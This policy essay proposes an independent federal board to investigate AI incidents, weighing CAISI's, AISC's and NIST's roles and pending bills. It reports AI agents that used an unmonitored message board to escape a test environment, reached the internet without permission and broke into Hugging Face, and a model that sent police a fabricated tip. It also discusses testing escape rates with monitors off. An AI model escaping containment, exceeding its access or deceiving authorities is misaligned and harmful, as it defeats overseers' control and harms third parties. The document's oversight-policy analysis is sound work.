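In September 2026, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, which would create a board much like the NTSB. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reported that the president would appoint the board's five members, subject to Senate confirmation, and that it could subpoena witnesses. It would have no regulatory power. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, the board would investigate major incidents on federal civilian systems and other systems, especially those that support critical infrastructure, and publish its findings. It would also examine breakdowns in regulatory oversight, so it could presumably look into whether a federal test had missed something.

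Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on November 18. The bill would put its board inside CISA. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* described rules on access to information and conflicts of interest, but no subpoena power. The board's location is a weakness because CISA helps run the review of frontier models under Executive Order 14409, so the board might have to criticize its own parent agency. Companies also distrusted the old Cyber Safety Review Board because they saw it as part of CISA.

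Both bills focus on cyber incidents, so they might not cover a model that helps someone make a nerve agent, or one that sends the police a fabricated tip, as an Anthropic model did in July.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a wider remit. It recommends an independent agency to find the root causes of significant AI incidents, alongside mandatory and voluntary reporting and a channel for reports from the public. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argued for a similar agency in September, in a Guardian article that Common Dreams summarized in *'Urgency Is Real'*. They want the agency to have the power to compel documents and testimony, and enough staff to examine the AI systems involved. To protect developers, it would open a case only when clear triggers were met,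 keep to the incident in question and take priority over other agencies' inquiries.

In November 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers. The paper recommended making CAISI the government's lead agency on AI risks. It separately called for a "mechanism for post-incident review" but did not clearly give that job to CAISI. The two jobs probably belong in separate bodies, since a review would often have to assess the lead agency's performance.

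The academic paper *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that a single agency gather the evidence, find the root cause and require AI companies to make the changes it recommends. This departs from the separation of powers in aviation, where the NTSB investigates and the FAA makes the rules.

### Why the investigator should be separate

CAISI might have to judge its own earlier work. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models in the OpenAI test that went wrong. According to Axios' source, CAISI had tested GPT-5.6 during its limited preview, which ended on July 9, the day the break-in began. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and CAISI may never have seen it, but a thorough investigator would still ask whether the center's tests had shown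 an agent exceeding its limits and, if so, what the center did about it. CAISI's staff shouldn't be the ones to answer those questions for the public.

The center also needs developers' goodwill. If it published a report blaming OpenAI for an accident, the company could stop sending it unreleased models. The British institute is in the same position. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that AI companies can withdraw cooperation at any time, and that nobody has to tell Parliament when a company refuses access. Neither body is known to have softened a finding for this reason, but an investigator shouldn't have an incentive to do so.

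The NSA's conflicts are more serious. Suppose its director decided that a model fell below the threshold for review, and the model later shut down a port. NSA investigators would be checking their own director's judgment, with a secret benchmark as a main piece of evidence, possibly while other NSA staff were using the same model to spy. The investigators might reach the right conclusion, but outsiders could not verify it.

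Aviation offers some support for separating these jobs. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that without independent investigators, operators tend to suppress incident reports and regulators tend to politicize them. It cites a proposal by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis to add independent investigators to the European Union's AI Act and to separate reporting from liability. The Act currently makes companies investigate their own incidents, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) found no specific requirement for AI system providers to report the results.

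An independent investigative body can do little without access to evidence. Connecticut plans a pilot from 2027 to 2030 in which up to five independent organizations will check AI models. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that these organizations can't compel anything from a company that declines to take part. It also cites a 2026 report for The Future Society, a nonprofit, in which Machado, Gor and Bilgin recommended that a statute give investigators access to incident data.

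### A division of tasks

The table shows one way to divide the work. The last column lists what current law lacks.

| Body | Main tasks | Existing authority | What Congress would have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CAISI** | Run tests for the investigator, measure how often a behavior recurs, and turn findings into guidance and standards | NIST's general role in AI standards | A duty to assist, placed on NIST's director because no statute establishes CAISI |
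| **AISC** | Check for foreign involvement, supply threat intelligence and handle classified evidence | Section 6504, which lets the NSA Director give the center new functions | A duty to assist, and limits on what the NSA can withhold |
| **Investigator** | Decide whether to open a case, secure the evidence, find the causes and recommend changes | None | The body itself, with subpoena power, preservation orders and its own budget |
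| **Prosecutors and regulators** | Bring charges, seek fines and write binding rules | Criminal, consumer protection and export laws | Rules on whose investigation comes first |

The investigator should decide alone whether to open a case, because giving either center a veto would bring back the conflicts of interest. Without the duty to assist, the NSA Director could still assign AISC to help under section 6504, but could just as easily withdraw that help when a case became embarrassing.

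CAISI would act as the investigator's laboratory. The investigator might ask how often a model leaves its test environment when a certain monitor is off. CAISI would design the experiment and report the results, and the investigator would decide what they implied about the cause. If an earlier CAISI test was in question, a different laboratory, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or the UK AI Security Institute, should do the work.

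### How a finding becomes a test or a standard

Suppose the investigator found that agents with unsolvable tasks had used an unmonitored software service to coordinate an escape, roughly as happened at OpenAI. CAISI could build a simulated network with the same weakness, give agents unsolvable tasks, and count how often they use the service to escape. CAISI would first test the model from the incident. If that model never escaped, the simulation would probably be missing something important.

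CAISI could then test other developers' models. If a model never escaped in 300 independent runs, CAISI could be about 95% confident that its true escape rate under those conditions was below 1%. The rate might be higher in a real company's network, so CAISI would have to describe the test conditions carefully. It could publish the method but keep the tasks private, as it does with PortBench.

The same finding could change written guidance. NIST could revise the October 2026 practices on incident readiness to specify how operators should isolate shared services, then submit the text to a standards body as a zero draft. An agency could require the practice in its contracts much sooner. For a classified finding, such as a foreign intelligence service's method of stealing model weights through a supplier, AISC could warn developers privately and update the guidance it must write under section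 6601.

None of the published proposals clearly requires CAISI to respond to an investigator. A rule modeled on the NTSB's statute could give NIST's director 90 days to say whether the agency would make a recommended change, and why. If a later incident showed that a test adopted in response had missed the same problem, the investigator could examine that test too.

### The Hugging Face incident under this arrangement

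The following timeline assumes that by the spring of 2026 Congress had created an independent board with subpoena power like the NTSB's and required developers to report near-misses. OpenAI's and Hugging Face's discoveries and their dates are real, but the board's actions and every deadline marked "assumed" are hypothetical. The seven-day deadline comes from the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous activity, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*.

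| Date | Who acts and how | Power used |
|---|---|---|
| **Early June 2026** | OpenAI reports that an agent used an improvised message board and reached the internet without permission. | New reporting duty, within seven days (assumed) |
| **June** | The board asks questions but opens no case. CAISI advises OpenAI on closing the route to the internet. | The board's power to request information; CAISI's voluntary agreement |
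| **July 16** | Hugging Face reports a break-in by unknown agents. | Voluntary report |
| **July 17** | The board tells companies whose servers carried the attack to keep their records. AISC looks for signs of a foreign operation, and CISA offers Hugging Face help. | New preservation power, used within 24 hours (assumed); AISC's new duty to assist; CISA's existing role |
| **July 21** | OpenAI tells the board that its agents were responsible. | New reporting duty, within 24 hours of making the connection (assumed) |
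| **July 22** | The board votes to open a case. It orders OpenAI to preserve the models' weights, the test environment, logs and staff messages, and to provide hashes of the files. | New investigative statute; vote within 24 hours (assumed) |
| **Late July and August** | Investigators interview staff at both companies and obtain records. An outside laboratory reruns the test, because CAISI had tested GPT-5.6. | Subpoenas, which a federal court can enforce |
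| **August 21** | The board publishes the basic facts and any urgent recommendations. | New publication duty, within 30 days (assumed) |
| **July 2027** | The board publishes its final report on the causes. | New publication duty, within 12 months (assumed) |
| **October 2027** | OpenAI and NIST's director reply to the recommendations. | New duty to reply, within 90 days (assumed) |

The early June report might have prevented the attack, but only if the OpenAI team had recognized the near-miss. A legal duty would at least have given the company a reason to train its staff to recognize near-misses.

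If the board had recommended in August that developers install automatic shutoffs, OpenAI might have had one in place when another research model escaped in September, although the company would have been free to ignore the recommendation.

The final report could settle disputes that the public record can't, such as who decided to restart the tests on July 8 and whether OpenAI discovered the problem itself. It could also cover the other victims. Branch cites a Reuters report that the agent had compromised a customer of a second company, Modal. The board couldn't fine OpenAI or order it to stop training, but California's attorney general could still sue, using evidence from his own investigation.

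### Defining incidents and near-misses

A bill written in response to the Hugging Face attack might not have covered it. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Moran and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a dangerous system shut down. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) noted that the bill would apply only to incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and involve a system offered to third parties. The attack began in a structured test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. European law has a similar weakness. Herbosch (2026) argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the EU act covered this attack but might not cover future ones.

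It makes sense to exempt some testing, because developers deliberately provoke bad behavior in tests and shouldn't have to report every simulated attack. A better rule would require a report when an agent affects anything outside the test or defeats a control meant to contain it. The rule should probably also cover prompt injections and planted backdoors, which the October guidance leaves out, because it may take an investigation to determine whether an outsider caused the behavior.

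The number of reports could be very large. In September, Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* relayed an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents. Reading 20,000 reports at an hour each would take ten people a year, so most near-misses should need only a short standard form. Staff could look for patterns and open full cases when, for example, an agent defeated a safeguard that several developers relied on. The ROOT CAUSE Act's published selection criteria would help staff choose cases, but its required majority vote could delay urgent ones unless staff could secure evidence first.

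Markey's bill would create a voluntary, anonymized system for reporting near-misses. This might work for a hospital that had narrowly avoided a hack, but anonymity would be harder to preserve for frontier developers, because there are so few of them that the technical details would often identify the company. Confidentiality and a ban on using the reports as grounds for a fine would probably reassure these developers more.

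NIST could collect the less urgent reports, those about flaws in AI systems. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* would have it run a voluntary program to gather and track such flaws, in consultation with CISA. If NIST and the investigative body shared a single intake form, companies would not have to guess whether a problem was a flaw, a near-miss or an incident.

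Victims need prompt notice too. OpenAI sent its late warning about the break-in in Australia to a government department's generic email address, according to Global News' *Canada watching OpenAI’s Australia hack ‘closely,’ officials say*. A reporting law should set a deadline for the warning and name the office that receives it.

### Trade secrets, model weights and classified evidence

An investigator would need to see trade secrets, including training methods and unreleased models. Federal employees who disclose them without legal authority can already be prosecuted under 18 U.S.C. 1905. The NTSB's rule on publishing trade secrets could apply here too. Outside experts would need to accept the same restrictions and have no stake in a competitor.

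Logs are easier to handle than weights because investigators could copy the relevant ones and leave unrelated users' conversations with the company. Copying the weights would create another target for spies, so they should normally stay on the developer's servers. Investigators would watch the developer's staff load the preserved model, and would check its hash and choose the tests themselves. They would move a copy to a secure government facility only if they couldn't trust the developer's equipment. The Kill Switch Act's emergency orders would also require a company to preserve its weights and telemetry (automatic records of a system's activity) for forensic review, according to HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*.

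No published proposal settles how an investigator would use the NSA's classified evidence. AISC could store it and explain it to investigators with security clearances, who should see the original material, not just a summary. The NSA Director would still need to protect sources, for instance by removing a foreign agent's name from the public report. But the director shouldn't be able to remove a finding because it makes the agency look bad. One solution would be for the investigator to publish an unclassified report and send the full version to the congressional intelligence committees, with a list of everything the NSA had asked to remove.

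Markey's board would cover federal civilian systems, so it might have no authority over an AI agent that damaged a classified military network. Congress could give the board authority over some of these cases or leave them to the Defense Department's own investigators. Leaving them to the department would be simpler, but the investigations would be less independent.

### Criminal cases running in parallel

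An incident may be both an accident and a crime. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an essay on the website of Rep. Lieu's office, argued that a person who did what OpenAI's models did would have committed a felony. AFP's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) pointed out that legal responsibility for a model that acts on its own is untested. Prosecutors may therefore need months to decide whether they have a case.

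The investigator shouldn't have to wait for prosecutors. The priority rule for NIST's building investigations would suit AI, since it lets investigators keep working during a criminal case. The investigator and prosecutors could use identical copies of the logs. The investigator would postpone an interview or withhold a detail if prosecutors showed that going ahead would damage their case.

Witnesses are harder to share, because they can refuse to incriminate themselves. Federal law (18 U.S.C. 6001–6005) lets certain agencies, with the Attorney General's approval, compel them to testify anyway, but bars prosecutors from using that testimony against them. Congress would have to extend that power to a new independent board. The board should use it rarely, because prosecutors who later charged the witness would have to prove that their evidence came from somewhere else.

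### Staff and cost

The NTSB's budget is about $350,000 per employee. At that rate, an AI investigative body with 60 staff would cost around $21 million a year, roughly twice CAISI's appropriation. The actual cost would probably be higher because AI specialists are expensive and reruns need computing power.

A new body would compete with CAISI for the same small group of experts. It could limit this by employing investigators and borrowing technical specialists for particular cases. Under a related House bill, the BRIDGE AI Act, CISA would try recruiting AI experts from universities, national laboratories and private companies, according to ExecutiveGov. Arnold and Llerena also suggested working with outside groups such as METR.

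Borrowed experts need strict conflict-of-interest rules. When the Biden administration was seeking subpoena power for the Cyber Safety Review Board, The Washington Times (2024) noted that some of the board's members worked full-time in the private sector. The NTSB's statute has a better model, special boards of inquiry whose public members must have relevant training and experience but no financial interest in any aviation company involved in the accident, according to FedLexGraph's *Chapter 11*, an unofficial copy of the law. Financial interests in AI can be less obvious, since a former OpenAI engineer may still own shares in the company, and an academic may depend on it for free access to models.

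### Duplication, candor and speed

None of the FBI, CISA, the FTC or Congress has the specific job of explaining why an AI system failed, although critics could reasonably object that they already investigate such events. The existing arrangement also duplicates a lot of work. On top of the states' demands, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 detailed questions and a document request for his inquiry, as Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reported.

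An investigative body couldn't stop states or Congress from opening their own inquiries, and the number of inquiries may soon grow. After the midterms, Markey joked about how much paper Democrats would need for all their subpoenas, and Lau and colleagues reported that some incoming House committee leaders opposed a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. A reliable public account of an incident would leave states and congressional committees with less investigative work to repeat.

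A more serious objection is that companies would share less with CAISI if an investigator could later obtain what they had told it. The investigator would need some of this material, particularly to check whether CAISI missed a warning. Congress could allow access only after a case opens, only to records about the models involved, and only to find causes. This would protect routine technical conversations better than giving CAISI itself subpoena power, though some lawyers would still advise companies to be cautious. Large developers may not object to the basic idea, since OpenAI has asked Congress for national rules on incident reporting.

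Slow investigations are also a problem. The NTSB took a year to investigate the collision near Washington, and a frontier developer might replace its model several times in that period. But the NTSB made urgent recommendations within two months, and an AI investigator could do the same. Weaknesses in test environments and monitoring often outlast a particular model, so a later report on them would still be useful.

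The longest delays usually come after the report. The NTSB has been recommending ADS-B In, the traffic-location equipment in the ROTOR Act, since 2008, according to WTOP News' *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’ after 67 deaths* (2026). Such delays are the best argument for the academic proposal to let one agency both investigate and require changes. But companies would have much more reason to hide mistakes from such an agency, and the agency might defend its own rules when they failed. Congress could instead let a separate regulator, such as the under secretary proposed in the FRONTIER Act, require changes.

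### Giving CAISI subpoena power instead

Congress could avoid creating a new agency by giving CAISI subpoena power and the job of investigating incidents. The center already has much of the expertise, and NIST's building investigations provide a legal model. It could probably start work sooner than a new agency, and at lower cost. Expanding the center already has some support. Representative Obernolte said the Hugging Face attack "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission", FedScoop reported, though he was asking for more resources, not subpoena power.

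Having CAISI investigate would be much better than leaving investigations to the companies. If OpenAI refused to provide its logs, CAISI could go to court, probably through the Attorney General. But a developer's engineers would know that the people testing their model could later investigate them. CAISI would also remain in the Commerce Department. The department used export controls against Anthropic, and OpenAI's agents have meddled with the department's websites. The White House, which has already told CAISI to pause its public reports, could try to delay an embarrassing one.

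A separate investigative team within NIST would be a reasonable compromise. It could have its own chief, budget and right to publish, and CAISI's testers would have no say in its conclusions. The team would still depend on NIST's director, who is currently also CAISI's acting director, so Congress would at least have to separate those two jobs. An independent board would take longer to set up, but it could investigate a failure by CAISI or the NSA without permission from either one's superiors.
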